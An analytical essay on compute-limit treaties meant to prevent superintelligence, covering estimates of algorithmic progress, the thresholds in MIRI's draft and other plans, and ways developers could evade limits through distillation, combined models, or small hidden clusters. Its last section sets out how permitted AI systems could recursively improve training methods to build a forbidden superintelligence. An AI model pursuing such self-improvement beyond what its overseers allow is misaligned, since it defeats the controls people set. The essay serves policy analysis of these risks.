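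However, Grok 4 shows only what its developer's methods could achieve in 2025. If methods are now ten times as efficient, its failure to be superintelligent shows only that 5 × 10^25 FLOP isn't enough for today's developers. The chance that superintelligence is possible below 10^27 FLOP is then 21%, and a limit that keeps the chance to 5% would be about 10^26 FLOP. One developer's failure also doesn't prove that nobody could have done better with the same compute. Barnett and Besiroglu faced a version of this problem when they tried to correct their own estimates. Ruling out everything below the largest run to date would make the probability jump from zero to a substantial value just above that run's compute, which makes little sense. They found no principled correction and settled for a workable one.

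More data should at least improve the trend lines, but the recent record is mixed. Forecasts for the automation of AI research have converged on the next few years, so forecasters have learned something from scaling. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the losses of OpenAI's models and found a sharp break in February 2026. The loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year before then and has been falling by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. At the old pace, OpenAI would have needed about three years to get from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. At the new pace, it needs between five and six months. A limit based on the four years of steady data before the break would have been badly wrong within months.

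A training run that doesn't produce superintelligence raises the lowest plausible estimate of the compute needed, but provides little evidence about the highest. The first run that could establish an upper bound is the one that produces superintelligence, which is the run the limit is supposed to prevent. Regulators could safely learn from past runs and keep the limit at or below the largest of them, but they couldn't use that evidence to set a limit just short of superintelligence.

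## Why a fixed compute limit permits stronger AI each year

Even if states managed to choose the right compute limit, it would eventually be too high. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so the best model a developer can legally build under a fixed limit improves every year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better data.

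### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure gains in training efficiency by comparing how much compute two methods need to reach the same result. If an old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some pretraining loss and a new one needs a quarter of that, the new method is four times as efficient. A developer who spends 10^24 FLOP on the new method gets a model that would once have taken 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The larger figure is called effective compute. A compute limit restricts the number of operations a developer performs, but a model's ability depends on effective compute.

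For several years the standard estimate came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. They then took the scaling law that relates loss to parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data:

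N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

Y is the year, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of improvement that best fit the data. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months by this estimate (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to threefold. The transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most language models now use, gave a 7.2-fold gain by itself (interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

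The estimate covers only pretraining and ends in 2023. Extended over nine years, it implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues did not directly observe a gain that large in their data. They also warned that some innovations may help only large models.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains by experiment. They trained small transformers, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to a typical notable model of 2023, it was 352-fold.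 By this estimate, efficiency improved 2.1-fold a year, and most of the gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more in larger training runs.

The extrapolation is a long one. Their experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and they drew conclusions about runs thousands of times larger.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han separated the effects of data and training recipes by training small models on combinations of public datasets and recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed to reach the same performance 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The combined gain was only 1.57-fold a year, partly because their runs, of up to 10^19 FLOP, were too small to benefit from some innovations. A developer under a compute limit can therefore get a stronger model from the same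 number of operations just by filtering web pages more carefully. This may not last, since sorting a fixed stock of text can only improve models so much.

Anson Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, has since become much less confident in any one figure. Ho's article for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collects estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year and reports a criticism that the rate in the 2024 study could be up to nine times too fast. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is now tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold, but Ho says this guess could easily change.

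### Falling prices

The price of using AI has fallen even faster, but price is different from training compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025), also led by Gundlach, cites an Epoch AI finding that the price per token at a fixed benchmark score may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the score. Cheaper chips and stronger competition lower that price without changing how anyone trains a model.

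The price of using a model can even fall because developers used more compute to train it. Patel and Han note that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much data, relative to model size, as would make the best use of training compute. They do this because a small model trained for longer costs less to run. A regulator who used the falling price to measure training efficiency would think training had become more efficient when it had become less so.

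Gundlach's price study estimates that efficiency improves about threefold a year, after removing the effects of competition and hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that figure beside the 2024 estimate and a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The two studies support each other less than their similar figures suggest, because the price study measures efficiency in running models and the 2024 study measures efficiency in training them.

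### What the 2026 loss figures show

Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration in the loss figures Pachocki published, which seems to suggest a much faster rate. But their chart plots 13 models against time, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same plot against training FLOP.

Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from efficiency. Suppose a new model has 40 times the effective compute of the last one. Its loss would be the same whether OpenAI used 40 times as many operations with the same methods or the same number of operations with methods 40 times as efficient. A fixed limit could have prevented the model only in the first case.

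*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a forum member, suggests a mixture of causes. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, a model known as Spud delivered the results of two years of research at once, and larger runs followed. The steep part of the curve would then show OpenAI catching up, and it would be a mistake to project it forward. gw offers this only as a working explanation, but it fits Mowshowitz's observation that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz also notes that the curve's shape is somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens and there is little test data.

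Two broader indexes of AI capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report on a METR research note. METR tentatively suggests this is because models differ in how well they use additional output.

Anthropic disclosed that some of its 2026 models advanced the frontier with under a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, which is better evidence of greater efficiency. The comparison doesn't give a yearly rate of efficiency gains, because xAI may have used its compute poorly, but it shows that AI can get much better without larger training runs.

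### How quickly a limit erodes

If efficiency improves g-fold a year, a capability that needs C FLOP today comes within a limit of L FLOP after

t = log(C / L) / log(g) years.

With C = 10^27, L = 10^24 and g = 3, t is 3 / 0.477, or about 6.3 years. If g is 10 instead, t is 3 years. The table gives t for several of the estimates.

| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the rate | Time for the compute needed to fall tenfold | Time to fall from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP |
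|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, small models | 5.1 years | 15.3 years |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.1 years | 9.3 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's current best guess | 1 year | 3 years |
| 50-fold | Top of Ho's 80% range | 7 months | 1.8 years |

Better training methods also shrink a fixed limit's safety margin, even if everyone complies. In the earlier example with a best guess of 10^28 FLOP, a limit of 5 × 10^24 FLOP left a 5% chance that superintelligence was possible under it. If methods improve threefold a year, that chance rises to 18% after three years. If they improve tenfold a year, it rises to 44% over the same period.

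These calculations assume that progress would continue at the same pace under a limit, but there is a serious argument that it would slow. If the most valuable innovations help only in larger runs, a ban on those runs prevents developers from benefiting from them. It also makes such innovations harder to discover, because they look unimpressive in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. They estimate that for runs held at 10^16 FLOP, efficiency might have improved only 20-fold in a decade, or about 1.35-fold a year. At that pace, the fall from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP would take 23 years.

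Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is real but small. He gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. To find the gain under a fixed limit, it should test the 2026 methods at the old 10^25 FLOP, where the gain might be 2.5-fold. At 2.5-fold a year, training methods would become a thousand times more efficient in 7.5 years, compared with 5.7 years at 3.3-fold.

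Davidson's comparison is closer to the situation a treaty would create. Developers would start with the transformer and everything else they have learned from large runs, and would lose only the added benefit of larger ones. Epoch AI also observed that capabilities had recently improved over a year with little growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A limit would likely slow its own erosion somewhat, but counting on 23 years would be rash.

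### Other ways to gain ability under the same limit

Reinforcement learning after pretraining is currently the most important of these. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's o3 had a capability score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, with roughly the same pretraining loss. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, though one of its four measures showed no change. That measure allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted.

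A limit on total training compute includes reinforcement learning, but much of that computation goes into generating the model's practice attempts. This is technically inference, and a company could record it that way unless the treaty says otherwise. The total also has to stay with the model when it changes hands. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP for each run, one company could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another could buy it and add 9 × 10^24 more. Even if the total is counted correctly, developers can still move computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning whenever that makes the model more capable.

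The limit does not cover additional inference unless it is part of training, and the hardware for it is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Three more years at 4.6-fold would make the capacity to run agents nearly 100 times as large under the same training limit. Developers pay for inference each time they run it, but they can reuse a better training method almost for free.

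In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's article on software progress reports that an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a modern teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, the student would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A limit of 10^25 FLOP that counts only the student's own training compute would permit this, and the teacher could be a model trained legally before the treaty.

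Distillation mostly spreads ability that already exists. A student that keeps 97% of its teacher's ability does not overtake the teacher, so distillation alone would not produce the first superintelligence. But it could quickly bring many developers up to the level of the strongest model whose outputs they can get. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card already trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. That comparison is based on the hardware needed to run a model, not to train one, and distillation is only one of the reasons the gap is small.

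Developers can also combine models. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and a company trains ten specialists with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, one for programming, one for biology and so on, then writes software that sends each part of a job to the right specialist. Each model is legal, but training the whole system took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the limit. A limit on total training compute would cover the combination only if it applied to systems as well as individual models. Together the specialists would do more than any one of them could, though they probably wouldn't match a single model trained with nine times the limit, because skills learned in one field often help in another.

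### What the remedies would cost

Regulators could offset this by lowering the limit on a schedule. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, dividing the limit by three each year keeps the maximum effective compute constant. Ordinary users would lose little if the schedule matched actual progress, because developers could still build models as good as last year's under the lower limit.

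It is hard to set an accurate schedule for lowering the limit because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. A schedule based on threefold progress would be far too slow if Ho's tenfold guess is right, while one based on tenfold progress would ban a lot of training unnecessarily if the true figure is three. The rate may also differ with the size of the run. Some methods work less well in small runs, so lowering the limit at the rate measured at the frontier could make legal models weaker each year.

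A falling limit also becomes harder to enforce. At 40% of rated speed, about 2,900 H100s would take 100 days to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. If the limit were cut threefold each year, it would be about 4 × 10^22 FLOP after five years, which 12 H100s could reach in the same 100 days. If it were cut tenfold each year, it would be 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could reach in three days. Inspectors can find a site with thousands of chips, but they would have little chance of monitoring everyone who owns a dozen. Annual cuts can therefore delay stronger AI for only a limited number of years unless states also collect or disable small stocks of chips.

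Counting all the compute that contributes to a model would deal with distillation and separately trained parts, but it would create a large accounting problem. If a teacher took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and its student 1.5 × 10^25, the student's full count is 5.15 × 10^26. A limit of 5 × 10^26 or lower would forbid every student of that teacher, however modest. Dividing the teacher's total among 100 students would add only 5 × 10^24 to each, which would encourage companies to train more students. The web also contains a lot of AI-generated text, so even a developer who had never deliberately used a teacher could not honestly report a contribution of zero.

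Aguirre's cap would limit inference, which means inspecting the everyday use of AI in hospitals, banks and software companies as well as a few large training runs. An inference cap would also weaken over time. If the efficiency of running AI improves threefold a year, as Gundlach's price study estimates, a fixed cap on operations per second allows ten times as much useful work after 2.1 years.

The remaining remedy is to slow the research itself, as MIRI's draft agreement would. One way is to restrict the compute available for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

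(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With labour unchanged, halving research compute slows progress by 27%, and cutting it to a tenth slows progress by 65%. With a tenth of the compute, erosion of the limit that would have taken 6.3 years takes almost 18. The exponents behind these figures are one modeller's assumption, and more labour, including labour by AI, would offset some of the cut.

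That would be a substantial delay, but experiments on training methods use the same chips and much of the same software as research on making AI safe or making medical AI cheaper to run. Inspectors would have to judge the purpose of each experiment, or states would have to ration all of them. Some improvements need hardly any compute to test, and a researcher can email the idea abroad. To stop these improvements, governments would have to restrict what scientists may study and publish, which is far more intrusive than capping the largest training runs.

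## Plans against superintelligence that set limits near or below today's models

A treaty aimed only at superintelligence could set its compute limit above every existing model, since none of them is a superintelligence. Among the main plans that name a number, only Aguirre's sets the limit that high. The US bill would pause training above about half of GPT-4's compute, and two draft treaties would ban it above about a twentieth. PauseAI wants a wider pause, but the limit it proposed in 2024, 10^25 FLOP, is ten times higher than the one in MIRI's agreement, which is named after superintelligence.

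### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer would have to report such a run in advance, hand over the code and give officials supervised access to the data. The run could start only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country could refuse. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 560 billion tokens takes about 10^22 FLOP, and training a 30-billion-parameter model on 5.6 trillion tokens takes about 10^24.

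Inspectors would check a developer's methods as well as the size of the training run. Supervised runs could use only techniques on a list kept by an international technical body. A technique invented after the agreement took effect would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research. The draft also counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so developers would gain no extra allowance by using less precise numbers.

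Post-training has its own limit of 10^23 FLOP, which covers any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that states can't stop people from running these models but think states can prevent large modifications. With 10^23 FLOP, a developer could train Llama 3.1-405B on another 41 billion tokens, which is 0.3% of its original training data but plenty for adapting it to a specialised field. The limit applies to each run, so a developer could propose several in a row, though inspectors would have to approve each one above 10^22 FLOP.

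The technical body could change all these numbers unless the United States or China vetoed the change. In an emergency its director-general could change them at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. The body could also test newly trained models to check whether the limits were still low enough. It could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considered safe, and some exempt runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP.

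A related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has the same training limits but spreads power more widely by giving control to a council of fifteen states, which could grant exemptions by a two-thirds vote. A developer could also treat thirty days of silence as approval, unless the agency had asked for more time. Both versions describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

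### The sixteen-chip rule

Developers could evade a limit on training runs by training in secret, so the draft also controls chips. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab.

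Scher and colleagues chose 16 by calculating what a hidden cluster could do. They assumed 8-bit precision, at which an H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, and 50% of rated speed:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

This is the same as running the chips at their full 16-bit speed. The times to reach the two main thresholds are then

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and

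10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years.

Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore finish a training run large enough to need permission in about a week, but one large enough to be banned would take two years. At 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, which is more typical, the runs would take 18 days and five years, respectively.

The rule gives the post-training limit much less protection. The same 16 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so a small group could download a strong model and illegally modify it in that time. Ten such clusters working together could also reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time. The draft would count them as one cluster because they share a job, but inspectors would have to discover that they were working together.

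Finding small clusters is the hardest part. Scher and colleagues think states could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. In a forum post explaining the thresholds, MIRI conceded that 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". One reader replied that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. If that is right, rules about clusters would not prevent it, because a single H100 can perform that much computation in little more than a day.

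Inspection would be easier at declared sites, where inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check the owner's account. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, at least with 2025 methods, so slower cables could let a data centre serve chatbot users but not train a large model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

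### Restricting research and chip design

The draft restricts research that would make the training limit ineffective. This includes research on better methods for training general AI, methods for training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would allow some of this research under supervision and ban the rest. States would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

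Scher and colleagues call research bans "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative, because better methods would otherwise make the training limit less and less effective, until dangerous AI could be built on ordinary home computers. An approach unrelated to today's neural networks might also need so little compute that a training limit wouldn't affect it.

Scher and colleagues think a ban on this research could work because few people can do it. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. That seems feasible for large projects. But they admit that a few people with ordinary computers could develop a new approach, which is also the case where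 the compute limit would help least.

Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal. But the restriction on chip design would affect people with no interest in superintelligence. For example, a hospital running an existing diagnostic model would benefit from chips that used less electricity. The draft restricts research on such chips because they would also make a secret data centre easier to hide.

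### MIRI's reasons for a low limit

Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The notes on the article describe this limit as slightly below the compute used for models near the frontier in August 2025, but the gap is larger than "slightly" suggests. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, five times the limit. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

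In its forum post, MIRI says it wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without much additional risk of catastrophe, and accepts that a limit set too low would waste "a huge amount of value". But nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake. Sanders used nearly the same comparison for his bill.

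MIRI also thought that 2025 models were close to having some dangerous abilities. AI companies had said they could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and MIRI thought AI might do frontier AI research by itself within a couple of years. A model that could do such research might be impossible to contain once trained, so the limit has to stop developers before they train one.

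The final reason is that MIRI expected an agreement to take effect one or two years after the draft, when 10^24 FLOP would produce a better model than it did in 2025. It probably does already. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match DeepSeek-R1 by about April 2026, 15 months after its release. MIRI's summary of the agreement in May 2026 kept the same thresholds.

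Scher and colleagues cite arms treaties as precedents for a limit below what already exists. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. MIRI's agreement is milder in that nobody would have to delete an existing model. But its limit would prevent AI models with many civilian uses, whereas warships and warheads have few.

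A reader of the forum post pointed out that the limit is also far lower than the thresholds in existing laws. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. Those laws only add duties for developers who exceed the thresholds, while MIRI would forbid training above its limit. The reader thought political feasibility had determined the legal thresholds. One of MIRI's authors replied that MIRI had focused largely on safety.

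### Other plans and their numbers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), drafted two years before MIRI's treaty, also sets its cap at 10^24 FLOP, which Miotti calls the Moratorium Threshold. Developers of systems above a lower Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP would have to follow safety rules, such as risk assessments and outside audits. Sixteen H100s can reach 10^21 FLOP in less than 18 hours. States would meet at least once a year to review the higher threshold. Miotti, who now leads ControlAI's campaign against superintelligence, expected them to lower both thresholds as methods improved.

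The treaty was never meant to prevent only superintelligence, since a separate clause bans human-level AI regardless of how much compute it uses. The treaty also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most of their training at 16 bits or fewer, so a company could argue that hardly any of its training counted. Negotiators could easily fix this flaw.

*A Narrow Path*, a later plan from ControlAI, aims to protect humanity from extinction by AI for at least 20 years, through states coordinating rather than one state pressuring the others. It sets conditions that AI development must meet and proposes policies to enforce them, including licences for developers and limits on recursive self-improvement. Whether a system is legal would therefore depend on regulators' judgement as well as the size of its training run.

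The US bill would permanently ban superintelligence as the bill defines it, and uses a compute threshold only for a temporary pause. Stan reports that the pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. The department would then grant charters to companies that build or sell advanced AI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, adds that new systems would need federal approval before deployment. The pause would apply only in the United States, though the bill commits the government to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

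Aguirre's caps are the highest. Appendix B of *Keep the Future Human* illustrates how states could limit training to 10^27 FLOP and inference to 10^20 FLOP/s. The US government would first ask every company that is based in America, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any run that might exceed the training cap. It would encourage other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift its own pause if they refused. Oversight and licensing would follow within about a year.

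The last column of the table compares each limit with the largest known training run, Grok 4's. Companies may since have trained larger models without saying so.

| Plan | Limit | Purpose of the limit | Compared with the largest known run at publication | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, November 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | Ban human-level AI, superintelligence and other dangerous systems | 1/21 of GPT-4 | 1/500 |
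| *A Narrow Path* | Conditions and licences | Prevent human extinction by AI for at least 20 years | Depends on regulators | Depends on regulators |
| Aguirre, March 2025 | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s for inference | Prevent superintelligence and hold back full AGI | 2.2 times Grok 3 | 2 times |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | Prevent superintelligence, with a safety margin | 1/500 of Grok 4 | 1/500 |
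| US bill, September 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | Pause advanced AI until rules exist | 1/50 of Grok 4 | 1/50 |

### What would stay legal

Miotti and MIRI set the same threshold, but their rules would affect users very differently. Miotti's treaty would ban possessing and using systems above the threshold, as well as developing them. GPT-4 was already on sale when he published the treaty, and would have had to be withdrawn. Today the treaty would also ban models that people run on their own machines, such as gpt-oss-120B.

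The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would restrict further training but not the use of existing models. If states had signed it in December 2026, people could have kept using GPT-6 Astra, and companies could have kept selling it from monitored data centres. Users could also have improved their results with better prompts, which the draft does not count as a training method. But Astra would have had no larger successor and could have received only modest further training. Countries outside the agreement would have had even less, because members would have refused to sell them AI chips.

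The draft does not restrict how people use legal models. Scher and colleagues did not think the AI of August 2025 could do much to bring superintelligence closer, so they saw no need for the more invasive inspections that limits on use would require.

The pause in the US bill applies to developing advanced systems, so it would not by itself remove existing ones from sale, though the bill's separate ban on precursor traits might. Companies could still train new models with less than 10^25 FLOP, which matters more than it once did because a strong model might now fit under that limit. Anthropic's request for a lower transparency threshold suggests that some of its models used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and a company that trained a little more efficiently might need less than 10^25.

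Every known model would be within the training cap in Aguirre's plan, but some could exceed the inference cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about what 100,000 H100s perform at full speed. One company could easily use that many chips to serve a popular chatbot. A treaty would therefore have to specify whether millions of separate conversations count as one running system. If they did, the cap would limit how much people could use an ordinary product, but if each conversation counted separately, the cap would allow the huge fleets of copies it is supposed to prevent.

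### Whether the margin is too wide

Critics can use MIRI's own figures to argue that its limit forbids far more than superintelligence. If the limit had always existed, it would have stopped the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained above it by mid-2025. None of them was a superintelligence, and MIRI agrees that even the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. The limit would also have prevented whatever good those models have done, apart from any uses that qualified for an exemption.

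MIRI accepts false alarms to gain a safety margin. It says its main goal is to prevent superintelligence, not all progress beyond today's frontier. Someone worried about jobs might want to prevent all such progress, because even slightly better AI could put people out of work. MIRI hopes that the dangerous level is above the current frontier but can't say how far above, so it recommends staying below the frontier as a precaution. In practice, people worried about superintelligence and people worried about jobs would therefore support the same treaty.

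The argument for a margin is sound, and the calculation of safe limits under uncertainty supports it, but the argument doesn't fully explain a margin this wide. Developers have already trained models with up to 500 times MIRI's limit, so 10^24 FLOP is very unlikely to produce superintelligence with today's methods. Most of the margin is there in case someone finds much better methods, and how long it would last depends on how well the research restrictions work. If they failed completely and methods improved threefold a year, a legal training run would match Grok 4 after about 5.7 years, or after about 2.7 years if methods improved tenfold a year.

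If the research restrictions worked, methods would hardly improve and the margin would not shrink. States could then probably allow runs close to the size of past ones without much danger, and would gain useful models. Larger runs are also easier to monitor. MIRI notes that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. The strongest argument for a limit of 10^24 FLOP is therefore that nobody would know for some years whether the research restrictions were working.

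That is a reasonable case for starting low, as long as states can raise the limit later. MIRI says that if progress in algorithms and data had stopped, scaling laws might allow solid predictions about larger runs. The agreement lets states raise the limit only if the United States and China both agree, and either might refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues also expect that the halt may need to last for decades, and they list the loss of beneficial AI among its drawbacks.

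### The plan closest to allowing near-future AI

Aguirre's plan has the highest numerical training cap. It is more than ten times the compute that Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, so developers could make considerably better AI for years without reaching it. However, the large run that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 would be illegal if the guess that it will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP is right.

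The cap also allows more capable models than it did when Aguirre proposed it in March 2025, because training methods have improved in the 21 months since. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^27 FLOP now would match one of almost 7 × 10^27 FLOP using March 2025 methods. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, it would match one of more than 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

The cap leaves room for successors to today's leading models, but regulators could still refuse them. Most would fall into Aguirre's strictest class, which requires approval before training.

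The US bill might eventually allow more, because the department could charter a system of any size that was neither a superintelligence nor a precursor. But the list of precursors is so broad that few advanced systems would qualify for a charter, and nobody knows how long the pause would last. In contrast to Aguirre's plan, MIRI's would let people keep the best AI that exists on the day it takes effect, but would allow almost none of the general AI that developers expect to build next.

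Supporters of a narrow ban therefore have to weigh room for near-future AI against the risk of setting the limit too high. Aguirre's cap would leave the most room, but under the earlier assumption of a best guess of 10^28 FLOP and a standard deviation of 2, it had a 31% chance of being too high, compared with about 2% for MIRI's limit. Both figures are lower given that past runs have not produced superintelligence, but Aguirre's cap remains the riskier of the two.

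## How permitted AI systems could help build a forbidden one

A treaty that limits training but not use would let a company run its legal models as AI researchers. If they found good enough training methods, the company could build a superintelligence without exceeding the limit. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But the first machine in the loop wouldn't need to be superintelligent, only good at AI research.

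Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and superintelligence would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. A company uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that does AI research about as well as its staff, and runs thousands of copies. The copies find methods that halve the compute needed for any given ability. The company uses these methods and the same amount of compute to train a second model, which is better at research than the first. After seven such halvings, a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP achieves what would have taken 1.15 × 10^27 FLOP with the original methods, and the result is a superintelligence. If the treaty also bans superintelligence explicitly, the last run breaks that rule, but an inspector who only counts operations could not tell it from the earlier runs.

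Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which hasn't happened yet. But partly automated AI research, in which people still choose the aims and check the results, would also weaken a compute limit. The British bill therefore makes it an offence to pursue automated AI research, regardless of how much compute it uses.

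### Whether the loop speeds up or slows down

The standard model of this loop comes from the economics of research:

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·R^λ

A is how much useful thinking the software lets a given set of chips do, and dA/dt is how fast the software improves. R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas run out. If β is above zero, each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is probably below 1, because twice as many researchers working at once will duplicate some of each other's work.

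While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, R rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good gets twice as much research out of the same chips. Putting A in place of R gives

dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β),

so the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The ratio λ/β, usually called r, is roughly the number of times software doubles whenever total research effort doubles.

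Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked through both cases in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. When r is 0.7, that factor is 1.35, so if the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year, which is fast, but progress keeps slowing, and Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle.

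If r is 3, the factor is 0.63, and the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If the times kept shrinking by this factor, even an endless series of doublings would take only 82 days in total. In reality, r would fall as the software approached the limit of what its hardware could support, but nobody knows how far above human ability that limit is.

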